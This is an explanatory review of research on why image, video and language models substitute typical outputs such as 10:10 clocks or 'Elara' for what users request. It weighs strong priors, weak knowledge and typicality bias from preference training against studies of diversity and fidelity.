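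Kang and Zwicker generated new videos for the 124 prompts that had still failed with repulsion, and judged the results themselves. Of the new videos, 52 no longer broke the request. We would expect something like this if the specific scene had a modest probability, although some of the change may come from having the researchers judge the videos instead of GPT-4o.

Of the 72 videos that were still wrong, 42 showed something other than the common scene GPT-4o had named. The researchers compared 29 of those 42 with Mochi's ordinary output for the same prompt, and none matched it. Pushing a model away from one typical scene can evidently make it produce a third scene that nobody asked for or predicted. In 21 of the 72 videos, the method had removed content that the two prompts shared.

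Kang and Zwicker did not count how often any of these scenes occurred in the training data. Snowy beaches are presumably rarer than tropical ones, but the experiment doesn't establish that this difference causes the default, or rule out a contribution from later training on people's preferences.

### Starting from something more common

Another group of methods adds a common prompt instead of subtracting one. The best known is R2F (2024), short for "rare to frequent". As Lee, Oh and colleagues (2026) explain in *ADAPT*, it uses GPT-4o to turn a request such as "a hairy frog" into "a hairy animal". The image model alternates between the two prompts for the first part of generation, then uses only the original.

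Adding one common prompt and subtracting another could both help because they are different kinds of prompt. For a hairy frog, the subtracted prompt describes its typical neighbour, an ordinary frog. The added prompt, "a hairy animal", keeps the unusual attribute and leaves out "frog", the word that makes hair less likely.

Ruan, Ni and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Thats Rare Is Lost* that switching to the rare prompt too late may produce a picture that shows only the frequent concept, while switching too early can make the picture unstable or cause it to drift from the intended meaning.

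R2F relies on GPT-4o, whose answers vary from one run to the next, to decide when to switch. ADAPT instead uses the image model's attention scores, which measure how strongly parts of the picture respond to each word. It switches once the scores suggest that the picture incorporates the relevant concepts.

Lee, Cha and colleagues avoid switching altogether. Their method, AAPB, blends the two estimates at every step:

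e(blend) = (1 − γ) × e(prompt) + γ × e(common)

The method recalculates the weight γ each time to keep the guided estimate as close as possible to the model's plain estimate for the request. Fixed values of γ worked best at about 0.3 to 0.5, but none did as well as the changing weight. The formula also allows γ to be negative, in which case the method pushes away from the common prompt, much as Kang and Zwicker's does.

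Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, return to subtraction. For a hairy octopus, their method, CI-Diff, uses "an octopus" as the common prompt and adds this term to the ordinary guidance:

s × [e(prompt) − e(common)]

The difference between the two estimates should mostly reflect the word "hairy". Because a large s can distort the animal, the method also uses an outline from a picture of a normal octopus to preserve its shape.

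Researchers usually compare these methods on RareBench, a set of 320 prompts for unusual things in eight categories. A language model scores how well each picture matches its prompt. The table gives average scores over the categories. SD3 and SD3.5 are versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

| System | Score in the studies of ADAPT and AAPB | Score in the study of CI-Diff |
|---|---|---|
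| SD3 alone | 61.5 | 73.6 |
| SD3 with R2F | 75.7 | 75.1 |
| SD3 with ADAPT | 83.1 | – |
| SD3 with AAPB | 84.1 | – |
| SD3.5 alone | – | 79.1 |
| SD3.5 with CI-Diff | – | 88.4 |

R2F scores about the same in both columns, but plain SD3 scores much higher in the second, so R2F's advantage shrinks from 14 points to 1.5. Because baseline scores vary this much, the 88.4 for CI-Diff is not comparable with the 84.1 for AAPB. In the second column, SD3.5 without any special method also scores higher than SD3 with R2F.

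Lee, Cha and colleagues tested deliberately poor common prompts on the five RareBench categories with a single object, where plain SD3 averaged 63.1. With arbitrary common prompts, R2F scored 68.0. With the word "object" in place of the animal, as in "a hairy object", it scored 81.6, slightly more than the 80.6 it got with GPT-4o's prompts. So R2F seems to gain little from finding a suitable hairy animal. Most of its benefit could come from leaving out the word "frog" for part of the process, as we would expect if that word pulls the picture towards ordinary, hairless frogs. AAPB did gain from better prompts, rising from 83.1 with "object" to 87.9 with GPT-4o's.

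Jiang and colleagues ran a similar check. When the request was for a hairy frog, subtracting "a frog" worked best, but subtracting "a car" or an empty prompt also improved on plain SD3.5. With an empty prompt, their extra term is s × [e(prompt) − e(none)], which has the same effect as increasing w in ordinary guidance. Some of the improvement may therefore come from stronger guidance towards the request, regardless of the common alternative.

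They also plotted the model's attention to particular words. For "a brownish octopus", attention to "brownish" stayed on the animal throughout, but attention to an unusual attribute spread out and faded in the middle and later steps. This suggests that the model responds to the unusual word at first and then loses it, though the evidence is a few illustrated examples.

### Telling a strong prior from weak knowledge

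The main objection to this view is that a strong prior and weak knowledge can produce the same behaviour. Two models might each draw a particular ferry correctly 9% of the time and otherwise draw a famous one. In the first model, the famous ferry is 1,000 times as probable as the right one before the name is taken into account, and the name raises the odds of the right one by a factor of 100. In the second, the famous ferry is only 10 times as probable beforehand, and the name doesn't change the odds because the model has learned nothing from it. Both models end up with odds of 1 to 10 for the right ferry, so a user who sees only the pictures cannot tell them apart.

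The two causes also tend to occur together. Something that is rare in the training data has a low prior, and the model has had few chances to learn which words go with it. McCoy and colleagues make this point about rot-10, a cipher that seldom appears online. GPT-4's answers often had almost nothing to do with the coded message, and many were well-known sayings, including one that began with Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The prior took over because the model had barely learned the cipher, although the output looks as if a strong prior had overridden what the model knew.

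Ku and colleagues connect such cases to cognitive scientists' distinction between competence (an underlying ability) and performance (what someone does on a given occasion). A model may have the ability but still fail because of how a question is worded or how a researcher scores the answer.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to change one factor and hold the other steady. McCoy and colleagues did this when they kept the cipher the same and changed "own" to "owl". A researcher can also keep the prior the same and strengthen the request. Suppose the user adds the ferry's home port, which favours the right boat by another 100 to 1 for a model that has learned the connection. The first model's odds rise to 10 to 1, so it draws the right ferry 91% of the time, while the second model stays at 9%.

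The clue has to identify the ferry without describing it, because a model that has never come across the boat can still draw it if told that it is small and wooden with a green funnel. Researchers can also test whether a model recognises the specific thing among several alternatives, without asking the model to produce it.

By this standard, the results on software versions look more like weak knowledge, because naming the version hardly helped. However, a version number may be a weaker clue than a ferry's home port.

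## The view that training on human preferences favours the typical

The first two explanations could apply to a model straight out of pretraining, but the third concerns the training that follows. When people compare two answers for a developer, they may pick the more familiar one even if the other is just as good, and a model that learns from many thousands of such choices will give familiar answers more often. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call people's preference for familiar answers typicality bias and argue that it is a basic cause of mode collapse.

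Proponents of this view cite older findings in psychology that people tend to like things better after seeing them repeatedly, and tend to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. If two letters seem equally good to a rater, a slight preference for the familiar one is enough to decide the comparison, even if the rater doesn't dislike the unusual one.

### From raters' choices to the model's answers

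Let p₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to a particular request. Zhang and colleagues use it to measure how typical an answer is, since a pretrained model gives high probabilities to the kinds of text it has seen most. They then split the reward that a model receives for an answer into parts:

r(y) = u(y) + α log p₀(y) + ε

Here u(y) is how useful the answer really is, α is the strength of the typicality bias, and ε is noise that does not depend on the answer.

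To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, and at 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, another open model.

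Raters therefore favoured typical text, but two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. The more typical one may also have been clearer or better organised, in which case part of the estimate reflects a reasonable preference for good writing.

The next step is to work out what this reward does to the model. In standard RLHF, training tries to maximise the average of r(y) minus a penalty, β × KL. KL (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best solution to this problem has a known form:

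p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

When we insert the reward from above, the typicality term becomes exp(α log p₀(y) / β), which is the same as p₀(y) to the power α/β. Combining it with the p₀(y) already there gives:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ × exp(u(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. Among equally useful answers, only the first factor differs, and raising probabilities to a power above 1 widens every gap between them. If the original model splits 60 to 40 between two answers and γ is 4, the new shares are proportional to 0.6⁴ and 0.4⁴, or 0.130 and 0.026, which gives a split of about 84 to 16.

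The power of 4 is only an illustration. An α of 0.57 and a β of 0.19 would produce it, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from log-probabilities per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer. We therefore can't combine their 0.57 with a developer's β to find a real model's exponent.

### When sharpening helps and when it hurts

The original model's probabilities already combine the prior with the details of the prompt. Sharpening raises the probability of whichever answer is already most likely. The table shows the effect of sharpening with a power of 4 when there are two equally useful candidates, the thing the user asked for and a similar but more typical answer.

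| Chance of the requested thing before | Chance after |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.98% |
| 60% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 16% |
| 9% | 0.01% |

If the model already tends to get the request right, sharpening makes it more reliable. The last row shows the local ferry from the previous section, which the model drew correctly about once in eleven attempts. After sharpening, the model would draw it correctly about once in 10,000 attempts.

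*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives a real example of both effects in Olmo 3, an open family of language models. In one test, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each question and kept the most common, which resembles very strong sharpening. On school mathematics problems, where the pretrained model was right 56% of the time, this voting added about 24 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate, because the misconception was often the most common answer.

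The calculation changes if raters notice that one answer fails to meet the request, because the faithful answer then has a higher u(y). Suppose the original odds of the right ferry are 1 to 10. For the trained model to draw it half the time, its advantage in usefulness has to be at least:

(α + β) × ln 10

With α at 0.57 and β at 0.19, that is 1.75. Without typicality bias it would be 0.44, so in this example the faithful answer needs four times as large an advantage to overcome the more typical one.

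Raters can easily supply that advantage when they can see the error. Anyone can see that a clock shows 10:10 instead of 2:35. But few people could tell whether a letter sounds like a Philadelphia Quaker of 1862, and if two letters look equally correct to them, they may choose the more familiar one. So we should expect typicality bias to cause the most substitution in requests that ordinary raters cannot check.

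### Preference collapse

Better raters would not remove every problem of this kind. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes one that would remain even if the reward model, which learns to predict raters' choices, represented human preferences perfectly.

In Xiao and colleagues' simplest example, 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. An accurate reward model scores the first slightly higher. If training only maximises that score, the generative model will give the first answer every time. The researchers use the term "preference collapse" for results like this, in which minority preferences virtually disappear.

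The KL penalty makes the result less extreme but introduces a bias of its own. In the standard model of preferences, the odds that people choose answer 1 over answer 2 are exp(r₁ − r₂). Combined with the solution above, this gives:

trained odds = original odds × (human odds)^(1/β)

The trained model is guaranteed to match human preferences only if the original model is equally likely to give either answer and β is 1. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first answer and the original model is equally likely to give either. With β at 0.5, the trained model gives the first answer 84% of the time, and with β at 0.1, more than 99.9% of the time. If β is 1 but the original model was already 9 times as likely to give the first answer as the second, the trained model gives the first answer about 95% of the time. The original model's tendencies therefore carry over into the trained model even when the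 raters have no typicality bias.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus of −log p(y), which is larger for less probable answers. The average of this bonus is the entropy of the model's answers, and the best solution becomes p(y) ∝ exp(r(y)), so each answer appears as often as people prefer it. They tested a version on two fairly small models, where it reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model by 29% (Llama-2-7B) and 41% (OPT-1.3B) compared with standard RLHF.

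Matching the spread of preferences makes sense for questions of taste, such as whether to recommend tea or coffee, but it would be a poor goal when the user asks for a clock showing 2:35. If 70% of raters pick the correct clock, the user still wants the correct clock every time, and preference collapse produces it. Collapse reduces fidelity when the majority picks a more typical output than the one requested, which could happen if most raters find a smooth modern letter more pleasant than one about cooks and muslin.

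### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also suggest a way to avoid mode collapse without retraining, which they call verbalized sampling. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. The idea is that the most probable reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, whereas the most probable reply to a request for jokes with probabilities is a spread of jokes similar to that in the pretraining data.

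In one test, they asked models to name a US state. With an ordinary prompt, the models kept answering California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave states with probabilities, the probabilities were close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of pretraining text. In another test, they asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye". The ordinary prompt repeatedly produced stories about a woman called Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling also produced stories about a friend's curt email and the last star going out.

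To measure variety, the researchers turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how dissimilar the embeddings were on average. In creative writing, verbalized sampling scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as ordinary prompts. People also rated its jokes as more varied, giving pairs an average of 3.01, compared with 1.83 for ordinary prompts, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

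However, pairs from a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, so for jokes the probabilities added almost nothing. They helped more with poems (2.39, against 2.07 for a plain list) and stories (3.06, against 2.76). *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a less favourable comparison on simple questions with many valid answers. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 93% of the valid ones when the prompt asked for all of them, but 87% when it also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B covered 92% without probabilities and 94% with them. Much of the benefit seems to come from the model having its earlier answers in context as it writes the next one.

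Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, applied the method to names like Elara. They had 20 models write stories with placeholders for the characters, then propose several sets of names with probabilities. On average, this cut the chance that two characters shared a name by 89%, though some of the gain may come from choosing names separately from writing the story. Giving the models a list of banned names worked badly because they began to overuse other names. Similarly, the video model Mochi sometimes produced a third, unrequested scene when Kang and Zwicker steered it away from the usual one.

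These methods suit loose requests better than exact ones. Five attempts at a Quaker letter are more likely than one to include a faithful version, but the user has to recognise it. Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing an exact request in a simulation where a model plays a particular person who is asked to donate to charity. With verbalized sampling, the simulated donations as a group came closer to those of the real participants, but individual simulated donors could still be far from the people they represent.

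### Which stage of training reduces variety

If raters' taste for the familiar were the main cause of homogenization, variety should fall mostly when developers begin training on preferences. Zhang and colleagues' own results do not fit this very well. They tested Tulu 3, an open family of models with a published version from each stage of training, by asking for poems. The pretrained model had a variety score of 45.4%. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, ordinary prompts scored 20.8%, and after preference training 10.8%. About 70% of the loss had therefore happened before the model learned from any comparisons. (Verbalized sampling kept the score at around 30% throughout.)

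The argument about stages is older than this study. In 2022, Janus's *Mysteries of mode collapse* described odd behaviour in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model. It strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random number between 0 and 100, and repeatedly replied that there was no one answer when asked whether bugs are real. Janus attributed this to RLHF, but later added a correction after learning that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model.

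The reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, came from work at Conjecture, an AI company. It compared text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated answers, with text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. The preference for 97 did not appear in the RLHF model, and across four prompts, entropy was not consistently lower after tuning. The post suggests that the KL penalty may explain this, since it keeps an RLHF model close to the original, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

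This evidence is thin, as the post acknowledges. It rests on a few prompts and on the entropy of the next token, which can miss repetition on a larger scale. One commenter described a model whose stories all ended in a wedding party. Such a model could have many options for each word and still end every story the same way.

Janus also made two observations that bear on the sharpening formula. If training only raised the original probabilities to a power, the ranking of the model's outputs would stay the same, and a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities, would undo the change. But text-davinci-002's ranking of random numbers seemed unrelated to that of davinci, the pretrained model Janus compared it with. A temperature of 1.4 also made little difference to text-davinci-002's answer about bugs, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense. The ranking comparison is weaker evidence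 because text-davinci-002 was based on a different pretrained model, code-davinci-002. Even so, sharpening alone is probably too simple a description of what post-training does.

A broader comparison suggests that the later stages of training reduce variety. In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested ten open models on two tasks that psychologists had already given to people. One task asks which of 88 colours goes best with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation", and the other asks questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The researchers simulated many individuals with each model and checked whether they differed from one another as people do. Models with preference training were generally as varied as their counterparts without it or less varied, except for Gemma models on the colour task when the researchers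 varied the temperature. No model matched human variety on the colour task, and only a few models, all without preference training, matched it on the other.

The most detailed evidence comes from Olmo 3, because its developers published every stage of several parallel versions. The Think version was trained to reason at length before answering, while the Instruct version answers directly. The RL-Zero version went through reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, without training on example answers or preferences. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on 15 tasks, and the table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

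| Version | Example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Think and Instruct ended up with nearly the same amount of variety but lost it at different stages of training. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the example answers, which came from only two other models for Think and from a wider range of sources for Instruct. By the time Think reached preference training, it had little variety left to lose. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct began from Think's weights after the first stage, so its 38% loss is what remained after a partial recovery. Olmo is also an imperfect test of human taste, because some of Instruct's preference data came from a GPT model acting as judge.

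A defender of the typicality bias explanation can point out that example answers may also carry raters' preferences. The examples for text-davinci-002 were answers that people had rated highly, so the model could have learned a preference for the familiar without any reinforcement learning. Sometimes the source is easier to identify. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work that traced one open model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

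Training on example answers does not always reduce variety, either. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as real respondents. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers and others less, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level. The effect on variety seems to depend more on what the examples contain than on the use of examples in training.

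### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of homogenization, compared answers both within and across models. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, and had more than 70 models answer 100 of them 50 times each. They compared embeddings of the answers by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8.

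Different models' responses also resembled each other, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. The study's most famous figure shows 25 models' metaphors about time in two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people judge each answer in a set. Reward models agreed less well with human ratings when the answers were similar in quality but people differed over which they liked. Training a model on such rewards would do little to preserve answers that only some users prefer.

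Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models and also examined answers from 43 of the original models. They found no two-cluster structure in either set, and several clustering methods all produced more than two groups. The weaver and related images appeared in only 3.3% of the original answers. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so time was a favourable example for the original claim.

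Their more general objection is that the random pairs of answers Jiang and colleagues used for comparison, which had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, answered different requests. Two answers to the same request will share a topic and often a length and tone, whatever ideas they contain. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had similarities above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas.

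This accounts for much of the original finding but not all of it. In a test that used a sampling method meant to increase variety, Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of all pairs from the same request were above 0.8, which is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas. One idea does dominate, although the description of two clusters was wrong. The river appeared in 80.5% of the newer models' metaphors and 90.2% of the older models'.

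People have long compared time to a river, and neither study has a human baseline, so we don't know whether the metaphor dominates more among models than it would among people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a baseline for three prompts but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

None of these river metaphors is a substitution, since the prompt asked for any metaphor about time. Another of Schaeffer and colleagues' prompts was more exact, telling the model to consider what metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. Among answers with an idea that the labelling model could identify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. The researchers did not report how often the model gave the metaphor it was supposed to avoid, which we would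 need to know to measure fidelity.

### Fidelity before and after post-training

Almost all of this evidence concerns variety, not fidelity. In Olmo, Think lost far more variety than RL-Zero but followed 79% of the instructions on IFEval, a test of format instructions that a program can check, while RL-Zero followed 49%. These are two differently trained models, not one model before and after preference training, but the result makes it hard to argue that post-training weakens fidelity in general.

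Only scattered reports point in the other direction. A commenter on the Conjecture post complained that text-davinci-003 and early versions of ChatGPT kept writing rhymed poems after being told not to, and even labelled them unrhymed, whereas text-davinci-002 easily produced other kinds of poetry. The comment describes substitution that got worse with RLHF well, but it is one person's experience with models that are now several years old.

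*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a proper test of this view. It compares pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks that require a model to adapt to examples in the prompt instead of relying on its general expectations. In one task, the model is given a person's answers to several survey questions and has to predict that person's next answer. A model that relies on what most people think will do badly when the person is unusual.

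The instruction-tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7, with no significant difference in 33. Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what developers train these models for. By contrast, on eight ordinary tests of general knowledge and skill, tuning improved accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and reduced it in 2.

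Some of the losses were small. On the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, accuracy at predicting individuals' answers fell from 42.1% to 40.4% for Gemma, from 41.1% to 40.6% for Qwen and from 41.6% to 39.4% for Llama. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may create strong priors that examples cannot easily override, but they do not test this against other explanations, such as too much training on questions with a single right answer. They also do not report whether the wrong predictions were the most common answers in the population. The instruction-tuned models had gone through several kinds of post-training, so the study cannot separate the effect of training on human preferences from the effects of the other kinds.

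Together with the IFEval results, this suggests that post-training helps when a request spells out what the user wants and can hurt when the model has to infer it from examples. A request for a Quaker letter may involve both. A tuned model could reliably obey an instruction to write "thee", yet be worse than its pretrained version at imitating Elizabeth Williams's style from two of her letters.

The evidence from pictures is even more limited. Bohacek and colleagues tested a preference-trained copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that it had a better overall mix of concepts. This counts against the idea that training on raters' preferences always pushes a model towards a few typical images, but it doesn't mean that each picture matched its own caption more closely.

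The damage Sorensen and colleagues found also seems avoidable. They collected data from more than 40 sources, including individual people's survey answers and draws from random distributions, and trained the pretrained models on part of it. Each training example described a task and gave several outputs, and the model learned to predict each output from the ones before it. On multiple-choice tasks from sources not used in this training, accuracy was about the same as the pretrained model's in 10 of 15 comparisons, better in 3 and worse in 2.

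## Tests of whether models can produce what they fail to deliver

When an image model draws a clock showing 10:10 instead of the requested 2:35, the picture alone doesn't show whether the model can't draw 2:35 or can but tends to draw the more usual time. A tester can check by rewording the request and giving it to the same model. If the right picture appears, the model can draw 2:35 in at least some circumstances. But if the new request also described how the clock should look, the success is weak evidence that the model already had the information needed to draw it.

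### Three clocks and four requests

Clocks suit this kind of test because a time is either right or wrong, and the tester can predict the likely error, 10:10. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, tested 52 image models available on Magnific, a commercial platform. Each picture had to contain three identical clocks in a row, set to 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The clocks were wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks, and the order of the times changed from round to round.

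All 52 models made pictures from a prompt that gave no time, and 67% of those pictures had all three clocks at 10:10. The 20 current models then received three more versions of the prompt. The first gave the times in digits. The second described the positions of the hands in words. For 2:35, the hour hand was seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3 and the minute hand was exactly at the 7. The third used the same words and attached a plain drawing of the three dials, with an instruction to take only the angles of the hands from it.

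Cazzaniga gave each picture a random code and had two AI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, report where the hands pointed. Neither reader was told which model had made the picture or which times it should show. Their readings agreed on 96% of the dials, and a third model or Cazzaniga settled the rest. A dial counted as correct if the minute hand was within five minutes of its target and the hour hand within 0.6 of an hour. Both readers could have misread a dial in the same way, and nobody has yet checked a sample of the dials they agreed on by eye.

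The table gives results for the 20 current models. The last row covers only 18, because the other two cannot accept this kind of drawing.

| Request about the time | Pictures with all three clocks right | Pictures with all three at 10:10 | Single dials at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69% | 74% |
| Digits | 34% | 21% | 25% |
| Hands described in words | 30% | 18% | 22% |
| Words and a drawn dial | 75% | 2% | 5% |

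On the 18 models that received all the versions, digits gave 38% and the drawing added 37 points (95% confidence interval 28 to 45). Cazzaniga repeated the test with 12 of the models on a second platform, Higgsfield, and got 54% with digits, 50% with words and 81% with the drawing.

Digits cut the share of pictures entirely at 10:10 by more than two thirds. Fewer than half of the remaining wrong dials showed 10:10, so many of the errors were not substitutions. Some dials had their hands swapped.

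Describing the hands' positions in words didn't help, which counts against both of the first two explanations. If the models only lacked information about where the hands go at 2:35, the description should have supplied it. If they had that information but also a strong prior for 10:10, a longer and more exact request should have made the right picture more likely. The models may be as bad at turning "seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3" into a picture as they are with "2:35".

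### Strong defaults and weak links

The averages hide large differences between models. The next table shows results for seven of the models on Magnific. The second column counts single dials, and the others count pictures with all three clocks right.

| Model | Dials at 10:10 with no time requested | Digits | Words | Words and a drawn dial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
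| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Flux.2 Pro | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Krea 2 | 21 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

GPT 2.5 Sunburst and its sibling GPT 2.5 Flare drew clocks at every requested time from text alone, on both platforms. A current model can therefore learn to draw clocks at unusual times. We can't tell how these two models learned it, because their training data is not public and the platforms may process prompts in ways users can't see.

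The most informative comparison is between Seedream 5 Pro and Ideogram 4.5, which shows that the strength of the 10:10 default does not decide whether a model draws the requested time. Seedream drew 10:10 almost every time when no time was requested, but followed the digits perfectly when they were given. Ideogram seldom chose 10:10, yet never got all three clocks right from text. Higgsfield gave the same result with twice as many pictures. Without a requested time, Seedream set 46 of 54 dials to 10:10 and Ideogram set 2 of 54. When given digits, Seedream followed them in all 18 pictures and Ideogram in none.

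In terms of Bayes' rule, these two models seem to differ less in their priors than in how strongly the words "2:35" favour the right picture. A weak link between a time and the position of the hands is a kind of missing knowledge, even in a model trained on many pictures of clocks. The comparison is inconclusive because how often a model draws 10:10 doesn't show how little probability it assigns to 2:35, and Ideogram may produce other times disproportionately often.

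MAI Image 2.5, Flux.2 Pro and Flux.2 Max set every dial to 10:10, whether the prompt gave no time, a time in digits or a time in words. When Cazzaniga attached the drawing, MAI got all nine pictures right, but Flux.2 Pro got only four and Flux.2 Max three.

### What a drawn dial supplies

MAI's nine correct pictures show that it can make a photographic clock with its hands at 2:35. This rules out the simplest form of the rarity explanation, that the training data has too few clocks showing other times for the model to be able to draw one.

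They don't prove that MAI had learned what 2:35 looks like, because the drawing contained the answer. A model could copy the angles of two lines without connecting them to a time, just as it could draw a green funnel on request without having learned what the local ferry looks like.

Some models also copied the drawing's style, which made their dials flatter and plainer. Cazzaniga points out that a plain dial may be easier to draw or to read, and suggests further tests with the same diagram without hands, a reference in a photographic style, and a drawing combined with digits. The diagram without hands would be especially useful because copying the angles could not explain any improvement.

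Six pictures from an earlier trial show more directly where the process fails. In these, the model wrote the requested time on the dial as text but left the hands at 10:10. Seedream 4 4K, for instance, printed 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in the small windows where watches show the date. The time had clearly reached the image generator, so the failure came in turning it into hand positions. Cazzaniga suggests that this step is weak and the prior for 10:10 is strong, but says the study cannot identify the mechanism.

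Another way to test this step is to avoid words. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, began with four older open models, Flux.1, SDXL, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5. Fewer than one in 100 of the models' clocks had both hands within 6° of the right position. The minute hand moves 6° in one minute, so this standard is much stricter than Cazzaniga's, and the two studies' percentages are not comparable.

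The researchers converted each time into two angles, measured clockwise from 12:

hour hand = 30° × (hours + minutes / 60)

minute hand = 6° × minutes

For 2:35, the hour hand is at 77.5° and the minute hand is at 210°. A small network turns the sine and cosine of each angle into a token, which takes the place of a word in the prompt. Sines and cosines change smoothly as a hand passes 12, whereas the angle jumps from 360° to 0°. The researchers trained this network, together with a small set of extra weights for Stable Diffusion 2.1, on pictures of clocks from the full 12-hour cycle. The share of clocks with both hands within 6° of the requested angles rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on how the researchers read the clocks.

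Most of the original model stayed unchanged, so much of the skill needed to draw such clocks was probably already there or easy to add. But the extra training also showed the model many clocks at unusual times, so the improvement could come from replacing words with angles, from better data, or from both.

The clock results favour an explanation that combines weak knowledge of how a time maps onto a pair of hands with a strong prior for 10:10. Where that knowledge is lacking, models that strongly tend to draw 10:10 draw it instead of the requested time. The results don't show whether training with human preferences contributes, because Cazzaniga did not compare models before and after it.

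### Five-legged animals

A researcher can also look inside a model for information that its output lacks. The clearest example comes from vision language models, which answer questions about pictures in text. These models read pictures instead of making them, but their task involves a similar conflict between a detail and an expectation.

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image model to add one leg to pictures of 91 familiar animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They then asked five leading models, all of which had scored 100% on unaltered pictures of familiar subjects, to count the legs. The models averaged 2.1% on the altered animals, and 94% of their wrong answers gave the usual number of legs, which the researchers had specified beforehand as the expected error.

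The researchers used linear probes to test whether a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, contained the information needed to distinguish four legs from five. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something from a model's internal numbers while the model stays unchanged. If the probe succeeds, the numbers contain the information in an accessible form. The researchers trained probes at three points in the model on 5,598 pictures of mammals and tested them on 696 others.

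| Where the answer comes from | Animals, four or five legs | Plain rectangles, four or five |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the output of the vision encoder | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Probe after conversion for the language model | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Probe on the last layer of the language model | 89.1% | 100.0% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

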